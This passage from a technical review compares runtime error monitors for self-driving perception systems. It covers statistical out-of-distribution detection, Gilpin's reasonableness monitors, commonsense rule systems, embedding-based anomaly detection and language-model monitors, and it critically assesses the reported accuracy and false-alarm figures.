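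## How the monitors compare with statistical detection and with newer monitors, to 2026

In her thesis, Gilpin did not test the monitors against out-of-distribution detection, a common statistical way to catch problems with a neural network while it runs. The simplest detectors examine only the input, not the network's answer. They measure how far the input is from a set of ordinary examples, such as the training data, and flag it if that distance exceeds a threshold.

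Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) use a simple score in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. They first collect observations from situations that a robot handled well. A neural network turns each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar observations. The score for a new observation x is then

score(x) = 1 − (highest cosine similarity between x and any stored embedding).

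Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. (Sinha and colleagues leave out the 1, which doesn't affect the ranking.) Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the stored scenes are A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and two new scenes arrive:

- (0.28, 0.96) is closest to C, with a similarity of 0.936, so it scores 0.064.
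- (−0.6, 0.8) is also closest to C, but with a similarity of only 0.28, so it scores 0.72.

To choose a threshold, the engineer scores each stored scene against the other stored scenes. A scores 0.2, and B and C each score 0.04. A threshold of 0.2 accepts all three and flags only the new scene that scored 0.72. A threshold of 0.04 flags both new scenes, but it also flags A, an ordinary scene. Lowering the threshold reduces missed errors but adds false alarms.

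An engineer might set the detector's threshold so that 95% of the stored scenes pass. If new ordinary scenes resemble the stored ones, about 5% of them will trigger a flag. At ten images a second, that is about one false alarm every two seconds, so the detector shares this problem with Gilpin's monitor. But the engineer can adjust the detector's threshold, which the yes-or-no monitor of 2018 didn't allow.

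### Unfamiliar inputs and implausible outputs

Gilpin argues that failures in a complex machine are not necessarily outliers, and that what sets them apart is the lack of an explanation. An input can be ordinary when the output makes no sense, and the reverse is also possible. This gives four cases:

| | Plausible output | Implausible output |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | Neither method flags it. A dog crosses an ordinary street and the network reports a child. | Only the monitor flags it. On an ordinary street, the network reports a mailbox crossing. |
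| Unfamiliar input | Only the detector flags it. The training data had no snow, and the network reports a snowdrift as a parked car. | Both flag it. A truck tows a whole house along the road, and the network reports a moving house. |

The dog is the most worrying case, because neither method tests whether a report is true. The monitor tests whether the reported event could happen, while the detector tests whether the network is working in conditions like those of its training, where networks also make mistakes. Catching the mistake requires other evidence about the same scene, such as a second sensor, an earlier image or the behaviour of other drivers. ADE can use a second sensor, but a monitor around the vision system alone cannot.

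Both methods flag the report of the house, although it is true. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a mistake than it seems, because they can both be wrong for similar reasons. In this case, nobody had stored a picture of a house being moved or entered the fact that houses sometimes travel by road. A car that acted only when both methods flagged a report would have fewer false alarms, but it would still have this one and would no longer catch the mailbox.

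Statistical detectors and reasonableness monitors also differ in upkeep. A detector needs a large collection of ordinary scenes but no rules, and it returns a number. If it flags a harmless but unusual building, an engineer can add more scenes and recalculate the threshold. A monitor can work without training data, but someone has to supply its rules and facts. It returns a sentence that an engineer can check for errors, and fixing one may only require deleting a link, such as the one that classified a hamburger as an animal.

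An obvious statistical baseline for the nuScenes test would have been to count how often each label occurs with each size and kind of motion, and flag the rare combinations. This might well have caught the "traffic cone" that was as tall as a pedestrian. ADE's size check similarly relies on the typical sizes of objects with a given label. So in that example, the monitor's advantage may be that it gives a readable reason, rather than that it detects errors better.

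### Gilpin's work since 2023

Gilpin (2023) returned to the whole-machine design in *Accountability Layers*, a one-page conference paper. She separates internal explanations, which pass between the parts of a machine to justify what each part did, from system explanations, which give a person a mostly causal account of what happened. She objects that nobody can correct a machine's explanation when it is wrong. Her new proposal is to let people or programs add layers to an explanation, such as annotations or a level of confidence. The paper has no experiments.

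*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain*, a 2024 position paper by Gilpin and Ilievski, discusses the weaknesses of rules more openly. Neuro-symbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit rules or facts. If a family of geese crosses the road, for example, it may be unclear whether the existing rule about animals is enough or someone should write a new one. Gilpin and Ilievski think that rules for every scenario are impractical and that a large set of specific rules can make a system less adaptable. They suggest using the symbolic part only when the neural part is uncertain or the scenario is out of scope.

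They also point out that many leading driving systems are now end-to-end, meaning that a single network turns sensor data into driving decisions. This is a serious difficulty for reasonableness monitors, because if the network never produces a label or a scene description, the monitor can check only the driving decision.

One result they report favours Gilpin's choice of commonsense knowledge. In an earlier experiment, researchers including Ilievski gave a language model extra commonsense knowledge, driving knowledge, or both, and tested it on unfamiliar questions about causes in traffic. The model did best with both and worst with neither. Commonsense knowledge helped more than driving knowledge overall, but driving knowledge was more useful on questions that depended on traffic rules.

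*Frame-Based Scenes Understanding* (Liu and Gilpin, 2025) applies frames to perception in self-driving cars. Frames are structured, usually symbolic descriptions, another idea that Gilpin takes from Minsky. Her *Publications* page also lists a 2023 paper on the semi-automated synthesis of driving rules, which would reduce the labour of writing them by hand. Most of her 2026 titles are on other subjects, such as legal reasoning and maps for touch and sound. One is about explaining individual neurons in the kind of network that her monitors check without looking inside.

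### Using other drivers as evidence

Keegan Kimbrell and colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas built a system much like the one Gilpin and Ilievski suggested, though they don't cite Gilpin. It targets plausible but false reports, which both a detector and a reasonableness monitor can miss. For example, a report that the traffic light is green is plausible by itself, but it is probably false if a line of cars is crossing in front.

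Neural networks turn the images from six cameras into a map of the surroundings and classify what each nearby vehicle is doing. The program then looks for groups of at least two vehicles that do the same thing in the same place within 20 seconds. Rules in Prolog, a logic programming language, draw conclusions from the groups:

- If a group is crossing the junction from the side, the light facing the car is red.
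- If the vehicle at the front of the queue has stopped, the light is red.
- If a group changes lanes at one spot with no junction nearby, something is blocking the lane.

If the network's output conflicts with the rules, the system follows the rules. An engineer can trace each correction to the rule that produced it and to the vehicles that triggered the rule.

*Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Kimbrell, 2025) reports tests of an early version in the CARLA simulator. The rules gave the right answer about the light in 96% of the images they applied to in one recording, and in all of them in another. Across all images, adding the rules raised accuracy from 48% to 95% in the first recording and from 76% to 84% in the second.

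In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the test to eight recordings from four simulated towns. Accuracy rose in all eight, by 5 to 56 percentage points. These gains are large, but the baseline was very poor. In five recordings, the network alone was right less than half the time on a question with two possible answers, mainly because it missed red lights. The number of red lights can be calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. In three of the eight recordings, a program that always answered "red" would have beaten the network and rules combined. In one of those three, it would have scored about 78%, against 67% for the combined system.

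The obstacle test has a similar weakness. The network detected a stopped vehicle in 23% to 93% of the images, depending on the recording, and the rules raised this to 100%. But every image had an obstruction and every recording had a group of cars changing lanes, so the test could not reveal false alarms.

The more interesting version calls on the rules only when the vision network's uncertainty passes a threshold. For traffic lights, Kimbrell and colleagues used a measure of uncertainty that rises with noise. For obstacles, they used one that rises when the input is unlike the training data, which is a form of out-of-distribution detection. The results were:

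| Task | Share caught by the network alone | Share caught with rules on call |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights, four recordings | 42% to 79% | 77% to 99% |
| Animals on the road, two recordings | 0% | 29% and 33% |

The network alone missed every animal because its training data contained none. The combined system raised no false alarms over animals, but it missed about two thirds of them because the uncertainty measure often failed to trigger the rules. Kimbrell and colleagues describe the program as using the uncertainty value to identify animals, so the results of that test may depend mostly on the statistical part of the system.

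Applying rules only when they seem necessary saves computation, but it brings back a weakness of statistical detection. If the network misreads a light in ordinary conditions and its uncertainty stays low, the system never applies the rules, so they can't correct the mistake.

### Comparing images with a store of normal scenes

Semantic anomalies are odd scenes made up entirely of familiar things, such as a stop sign on a billboard or a truck carrying traffic lights. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) tried to detect them with a score like the one in the worked example. They divided each image into 256 patches, computed an embedding for each patch and compared it with those from normal scenes. A second version first found the outlines of objects and averaged the patches inside each outline. They also discarded small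 isolated regions to reduce false alarms.

They tested both versions on simulated scenes from CARLA and compared them with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024. The object-based version with the filter did best overall among their own methods:

| Scenes | GPT-4o: caught | GPT-4o: false alarms | Object-based: caught | Object-based: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 33% | 3% | 44% | 17% |
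| Trucks carrying traffic lights | 30% | 6% | 54% | 17% |
| Stop signs on billboards | 12% | 3% | 17% | 11% |
| Unfamiliar objects | 62% | 8% | 37% | 18% |

Both methods missed most of the anomalies, and the embeddings caught more of them but raised many more false alarms. GPT-4o is also far behind the models of 2026, so matching it is little evidence of how embeddings compare with a current model.

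Ronecker and colleagues found that the patch-based version responded mostly to visual novelty. In one scene, it flagged a Tesla Cybertruck, which the normal scenes didn't include, but not the traffic lights the truck was carrying. It also flagged vegetation and unusual buildings. Unlike a single score, the system can show where in the image the anomaly is, but it gives no reason and has no rule to trace. An engineer who saw the Cybertruck outlined in red could easily assume that the system had detected the traffic lights.

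### Language models as monitors

A language model can judge whether a scene makes sense without anyone entering facts about objects such as mailboxes. Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their design is close to Gilpin's 2018 monitor, although they don't cite her. An object detector describes the scene in words, and a language model reads the description, reasons step by step and labels the scene "normal" or "anomaly" with a level of confidence.

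Loukas and colleagues tested four language models, all small or old by 2026 standards, on 12 real scenes that had confused self-driving systems. The models often disagreed. For a car with a rear advertisement showing cyclists, three models gave confidences of 5%, 6% and 10% that the scene was anomalous, and the fourth gave 90%. For a traffic officer directing vehicles by hand, two gave confidences above 80% and two gave 10% or less.

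Even the good results are hard to interpret. The object detector needs a list of phrases to look for, and the researchers included phrases for the 12 anomalies, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights". This gave the language model much of the answer. A car on the road would have no such list for an anomaly that nobody had foreseen. The published results also include no normal scenes, so they give no false alarm rate.

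Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*. (A VLM, or vision-language model, takes images as well as text.) Their monitor checks what the car does instead of how it labels the scene, so it would also work with an end-to-end driving system. It has two steps:

1. The model watches 2.5 seconds of video that end before the car's decisive action, and chooses what the car should do: continue, slow, stop or wait.
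2. The model reads a short description of what the car did and compares it with that choice under a fixed rule.

Under the rule, "continue" and "slow" both permit a car that continued or slowed. "Stop" permits one that stopped or waited, and "wait" permits only one that waited. Anything else is an anomaly. These categories are coarse, like Gilpin's anchor points, so a car that slows for no reason does not count as an anomaly.

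The researchers generated 235 video clips with an AI model, 110 of them showing the wrong action for the scene and 125 the right one. They compared the two-step monitor with the same model judging the whole video in one step:

| Method | Accuracy | Wrong actions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 74.5% | 53.6% | 7.2% |
| Two steps with the rule | 83.0% | 77.3% | 12.0% |

The two-step monitor caught far more of the wrong actions but raised 15 false alarms instead of 9. One instruction was a reminder to distinguish pictures of objects from real ones, and the researchers chose its wording after testing more than 30 versions on these same clips. The monitor could therefore be less accurate on new scenes. None of the footage came from real roads.

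When the model made an acceptable choice in the first step, it applied the rule correctly in 180 of 181 clips. The hard part is working out what the scene requires. In a variant with hand-marked decision times, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture of a stop sign. It caught only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are more dangerous.

That variant is also slow, taking a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre chip. A car at 45 mph travels more than half a mile in that time. Sinha and colleagues had already proposed a way around such delays. Their embedding detector runs 20 times a second on a small onboard computer and calls a language model only after it flags an anomaly. While the model assesses whether the anomaly matters, the robot follows a plan that keeps several safe fallbacks open. As with Kimbrell's rules, though, the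 slower reasoning never starts if the detector misses the problem.

An engineer can trace only part of the Adejumo monitor's verdict to a rule. In one clip, a car stops on a highway because of a stop sign painted on a billboard. The vision-language model generated an explanation that a real stop sign would never hang over a free-flowing highway, so the car should continue, and the rule then marked the stop as an anomaly. This is the kind of everyday knowledge Gilpin wanted from ConceptNet. Nobody had to enter it, but it also can't be traced to a stored fact, so if the model misclassified a hamburger as an animal, an engineer would have no bad link to delete. The model is itself an opaque subsystem, and its written reason may not reflect how it produced its answer.
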